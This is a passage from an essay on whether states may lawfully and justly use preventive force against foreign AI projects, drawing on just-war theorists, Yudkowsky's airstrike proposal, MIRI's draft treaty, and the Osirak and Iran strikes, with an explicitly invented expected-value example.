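Those who think self-defence permits force before an attack usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied rebels in Canada. In 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A large training run lasts for months, so a state considering force against one would have time to deliberate and would struggle to meet Webster's test.

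*Potentials of "Anticipatory Self-Defence"* (Xing, 2024) describes how the Bush doctrine dropped this requirement and its supporters pointed to the speed of modern threats. With AI, they could add that once a loss of control is imminent, it may be too late to defend against it. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but McMahan considers it uncontroversial that preventive war is illegal now.

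In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. A government that threatened to bomb foreign AI projects to deter them would therefore have a legal problem even if it never carried out the threat.

### Who would be liable to attack

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer lets a state strike somewhat earlier than Webster did, provided that the other side clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and that waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met these conditions in June 1967, when Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and massed troops near the border. A company that might lose control of an AI system does not meet the condition of intent, however dangerous its work, because it does not mean to injure anyone.

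Luban largely agrees with Walzer in rejecting a general right to preventive war. In *Preventive War* (2004), he argues that such a right would make war part of ordinary politics. Governments would act on guesses about what a rival might do years later, which even the rival's own leaders may not know. Nobody could find out afterwards whether a guess had been right. He allows an exception for serious threats from rogue states, and his model is Hitler's Germany, whose government praised aggression, practised violence and was rearming.

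Luban's limits on that exception would exclude most fears about AI. Only the threatened state may act, and it must face a physical danger to its people and territory, so losing a market or a technological lead would not count. The gravity of the danger must also come from the target's deliberate actions, which seems to exclude accidents. A government that openly planned conquest and was building AI for that purpose would fit the exception much better.

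McMahan judges preventive war by what the people it would kill have done. In one of his examples, you will soon be temporarily paralysed, your enemy has written a plan to kill you then, and the police do not believe you. McMahan thinks you may kill him first, because his planning has made him liable to attack. He contrasts this with a five-year-old whose genes make him almost certain to become a serial killer. Locking the boy up might be necessary, but it would wrong him, since he has done nothing yet. Most soldiers who die in a preventive war are closer to the boy, because they know nothing of their leaders' plans. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice.

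The people in a data centre are mostly technicians, guards and cleaners. A researcher who knowingly builds a reckless system bears more responsibility than McMahan's unwitting conscript, but may work far from it. Even a strike on an empty building could harm people who had no part in the project, such as patients in a hospital that relied on the same computers.

### Three texts that mention force

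Yudkowsky (2023) made the best-known call for force over AI in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time magazine that March. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs worldwide, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside such an agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

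Some readers took this as an ordinary call for an enforceable treaty. In a discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that it went further, because Yudkowsky would attack countries that had never signed. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. The headline was a little unfair, since he accepted a risk of war but did not prefer war. He did, however, rank preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. That ranking is easier to accept for someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that continued AI development will probably cause extinction.

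*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts a standoff it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. It argues that if one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, because they will expect to lose their security whether it succeeds or escapes control. The prospect of sabotage should deter any state from trying. In this account, rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks if necessary. Physical attacks on data centres come late in the sequence, and the paper calls them "likely unnecessary".

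Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks, and compare their paper to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. That describes their prediction fairly, but they also advise states to improve their ability to disrupt rival projects by cyberattack and to make their readiness to do so common knowledge. To limit the damage, they want states to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack, place large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes a consumer service for a bid for dominance.

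*Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence as a promising strategy, especially if strong evidence emerged that a catastrophe was close, but finds several weaknesses in this version. Threats of sabotage may escalate into war, and they would probably slow AI without stopping it for good. If developers learned to resist hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with nuclear deterrence also tends to hide the fact that a missile launch is hard to mistake, whereas a rival would have to infer a bid for AI dominance from research it can barely see.

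The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty that includes terms for using force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council.

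Under Article XII, any member could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military attack, on credible evidence that a state or other actor was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. The target need not have joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council would have to come first. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not seek territory or a change of government. The Council would review the action afterwards. A country could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it.

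Scher and colleagues call such actions pre-emptive and base them on Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many would be preventive by McMahan's definitions, because their draft covers work aimed at superintelligence even if the result is distant.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) doubts that a treaty would need this kind of enforcement. If leaders understood that a race would endanger them all, the prospect of conflict might be enough to make them comply. This is plausible for leaders who share that belief, but Scher and colleagues want force available against those who do not. Those leaders are the most dangerous case, and a treaty that depended on shared belief would not restrain them.

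### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished French-built reactor outside Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence. Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The resolution also held that Iraq was entitled to redress and recognised its "inalienable sovereign right" to develop technology and nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided this was consistent with the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. China and others now claim a similarly worded right to develop AI.

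McMahan accepts that the raid was illegal but thinks there is a very strong case that it was legitimate. Iraq had never signed an armistice with Israel, a Baghdad newspaper had said the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy", and bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material. He also relies on the claim that the raid caused no casualties, but it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, which weakens the part of his argument most important to his own theory.

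People still disagree about whether the raid worked. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary in 1991, thanked the Israelis for making that year's war against Iraq easier. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the raid, and that the attack drove Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. Inspectors uncovered a large hidden enrichment effort after the 1991 war. The raid could have closed one route to a bomb and pushed Iraq onto another that was harder to detect, and there is no way to know which effect was greater.

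An attack on an AI programme could have the same result more quickly. Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, and its secret enrichment effort had not produced a bomb ten years later. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep copies of a trained model in several places and move its next project somewhere secret.

### Iran

On 12 June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had breached its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel told the Security Council that it was removing an existential and imminent threat, and argued that the two countries were already in an armed conflict. The United States said it had acted in collective self-defence, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Yet American intelligence agencies had assessed in March that Iran was not building a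 nuclear weapon. If they were right, the threat was Iran's future ability to build one, which is the usual justification for preventive force.

A second American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives Iran's alleged nuclear development as the reason.

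The damage to buildings is fairly clear. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that in October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, saw no evidence of repairs.

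Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is, though Grossi told Sputnik he believed it was still at the nuclear sites. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities". Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported in November that four Western governments had accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors.

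The attacks on Iran probably set back its ability to enrich uranium, but outsiders now know less about what it has. An attack on an AI programme that had the same result would be a bad trade, because much of the danger from AI depends on what outsiders cannot see.

Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that Trump defended the Iran campaign in the same speech in which he refused to "stifle growth" of AI. Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the United States has accepted no comparable limit on AI, and a defender could cite this real difference to reconcile the two positions. But a broken promise is a reason to go to the IAEA and the Security Council, and does not by itself give another state a right to bomb.

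### A sum with invented numbers

Suppose country A thinks that country B's AI programme has a 1 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people. A also thinks that a strike has a 30 per cent chance of removing the danger for good and a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 100 million. On average, the strike would prevent about 2.5 million deaths (0.01 × 0.30 × 830 million) and cause 5 million (0.05 × 100 million), so it would be disproportionate. The deaths prevented and caused would be equal if B's programme had about a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe.

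The table keeps A's estimates of success and escalation and changes only the catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths from war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 830 million | 0.9 million | 5 million |
| 1% | 830 million | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| 3% | 830 million | 7.5 million | 5 million |
| 10% | 8.3 billion | 249 million | 5 million |

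The lowest chance is the top of the range from the forecasting tournaments mentioned earlier, and 10 per cent is roughly the chance of extinction that many experts accept, according to Scher and colleagues. The strike causes nearly six times as many deaths as it prevents at the lowest chance, but prevents about 50 times as many as it causes at 10 per cent. Both estimates of the chance are for AI in general, so they exaggerate what A could gain by destroying one programme.

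The chance of success is just as uncertain. If another developer would reach the same point a year later, the strike might have only a 5 per cent chance of removing the danger, and the break-even chance of catastrophe would rise to 12 per cent. A could not find out by experiment which row of the table describes its situation. Even if A attacked and no catastrophe followed, A and B could still disagree about whether the strike had worked or there had never been a danger.

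The American judge Richard Posner defended pre-emptive war with a numerical example. In *Consequentialism for beginners*, John Q (2004) replied that one should ask whether to judge a single attack or a general rule against such attacks. The choice makes a large difference when state A is considering a strike on state B's AI programme, because B can make the same calculation. If A's programme is as dangerous as B's, any calculation that justifies A striking B also justifies the reverse.

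In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Shue (2005) draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain why this makes matters worse for both. Where states generally accept that nobody may strike first, each can wait, because its rival is probably waiting too. Once prevention is permissible, each has reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear, and so to attack first. If that fear raised the chance of a major war from 5 to 15 per cent, the break-even chance of catastrophe would rise from 2 to 6 per cent. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who would attack whatever their enemies did. The leading AI powers would not do that, so his argument applies fully to them.

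History also suggests some humility about such calculations. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have never fought a nuclear war.

### Agreed force and force chosen alone

The Security Council has more legal freedom to use force than any single state. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it may authorise force against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an attack. In 2004 a UN panel on security threats advised any state with good evidence for preventive action to bring it to the Council. In *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, Lango asks whether the UN should take such action itself, and applies the usual tests of a just war, such as proportionality and last resort.

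Self-determination is a fairly weak objection to force that the Security Council authorises, because states accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN. The stronger objection is that the Council treats states unequally. The United States and China can each veto any resolution authorising force, so the Council could approve an attack on a data centre in Pakistan but never one in California or Hangzhou.

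A treaty could treat its members more equally. If American and Chinese citizens freely agreed that others could destroy an illegal project on their soil, the agreement would be an exercise of self-determination. But the draft treaty weakens this argument by leaving a country open to attack after it withdraws. It would also cover countries that never joined, though a treaty cannot take away their rights under the UN Charter. If Nigeria had not joined, an attack on a project there would need the same legal justification as it would without the treaty.

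The draft also provides less collective control than it appears to, because each member decides for itself when the evidence is good enough and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. If the United States or China attacked, it would help judge its own case. A better design would require approval in advance, based on evidence from independent inspectors, with a narrow exception for emergencies. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed something similar for preventive force in 2004. Under their proposal, a state would first have to make its case to other governments and then answer to an impartial body, which could hold it to account if the case proved false.

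When one state decides alone to use force, self-determination counts against the attack in two ways. B's people would suffer for a programme they may never have chosen, especially if their government kept it secret. Outsiders would also bear the risk of war. In the original example, A objects to a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe but responds by creating a 5 per cent chance of a major war, and Barbadians have no say in either. If B wronged them by running the first risk, A would also wrong them by attacking.

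B cannot reply that self-determination gives it a right to endanger everyone, since Stilz and Pettit both deny that it does. But that does not mean A may decide what happens to B. A's claim would be more credible if A had published its evidence, tried milder measures and opened its own laboratories to the same inspectors. It would be least credible if A were building the same technology, because destroying B's programme could then leave A with a monopoly that all other peoples have reason to fear.
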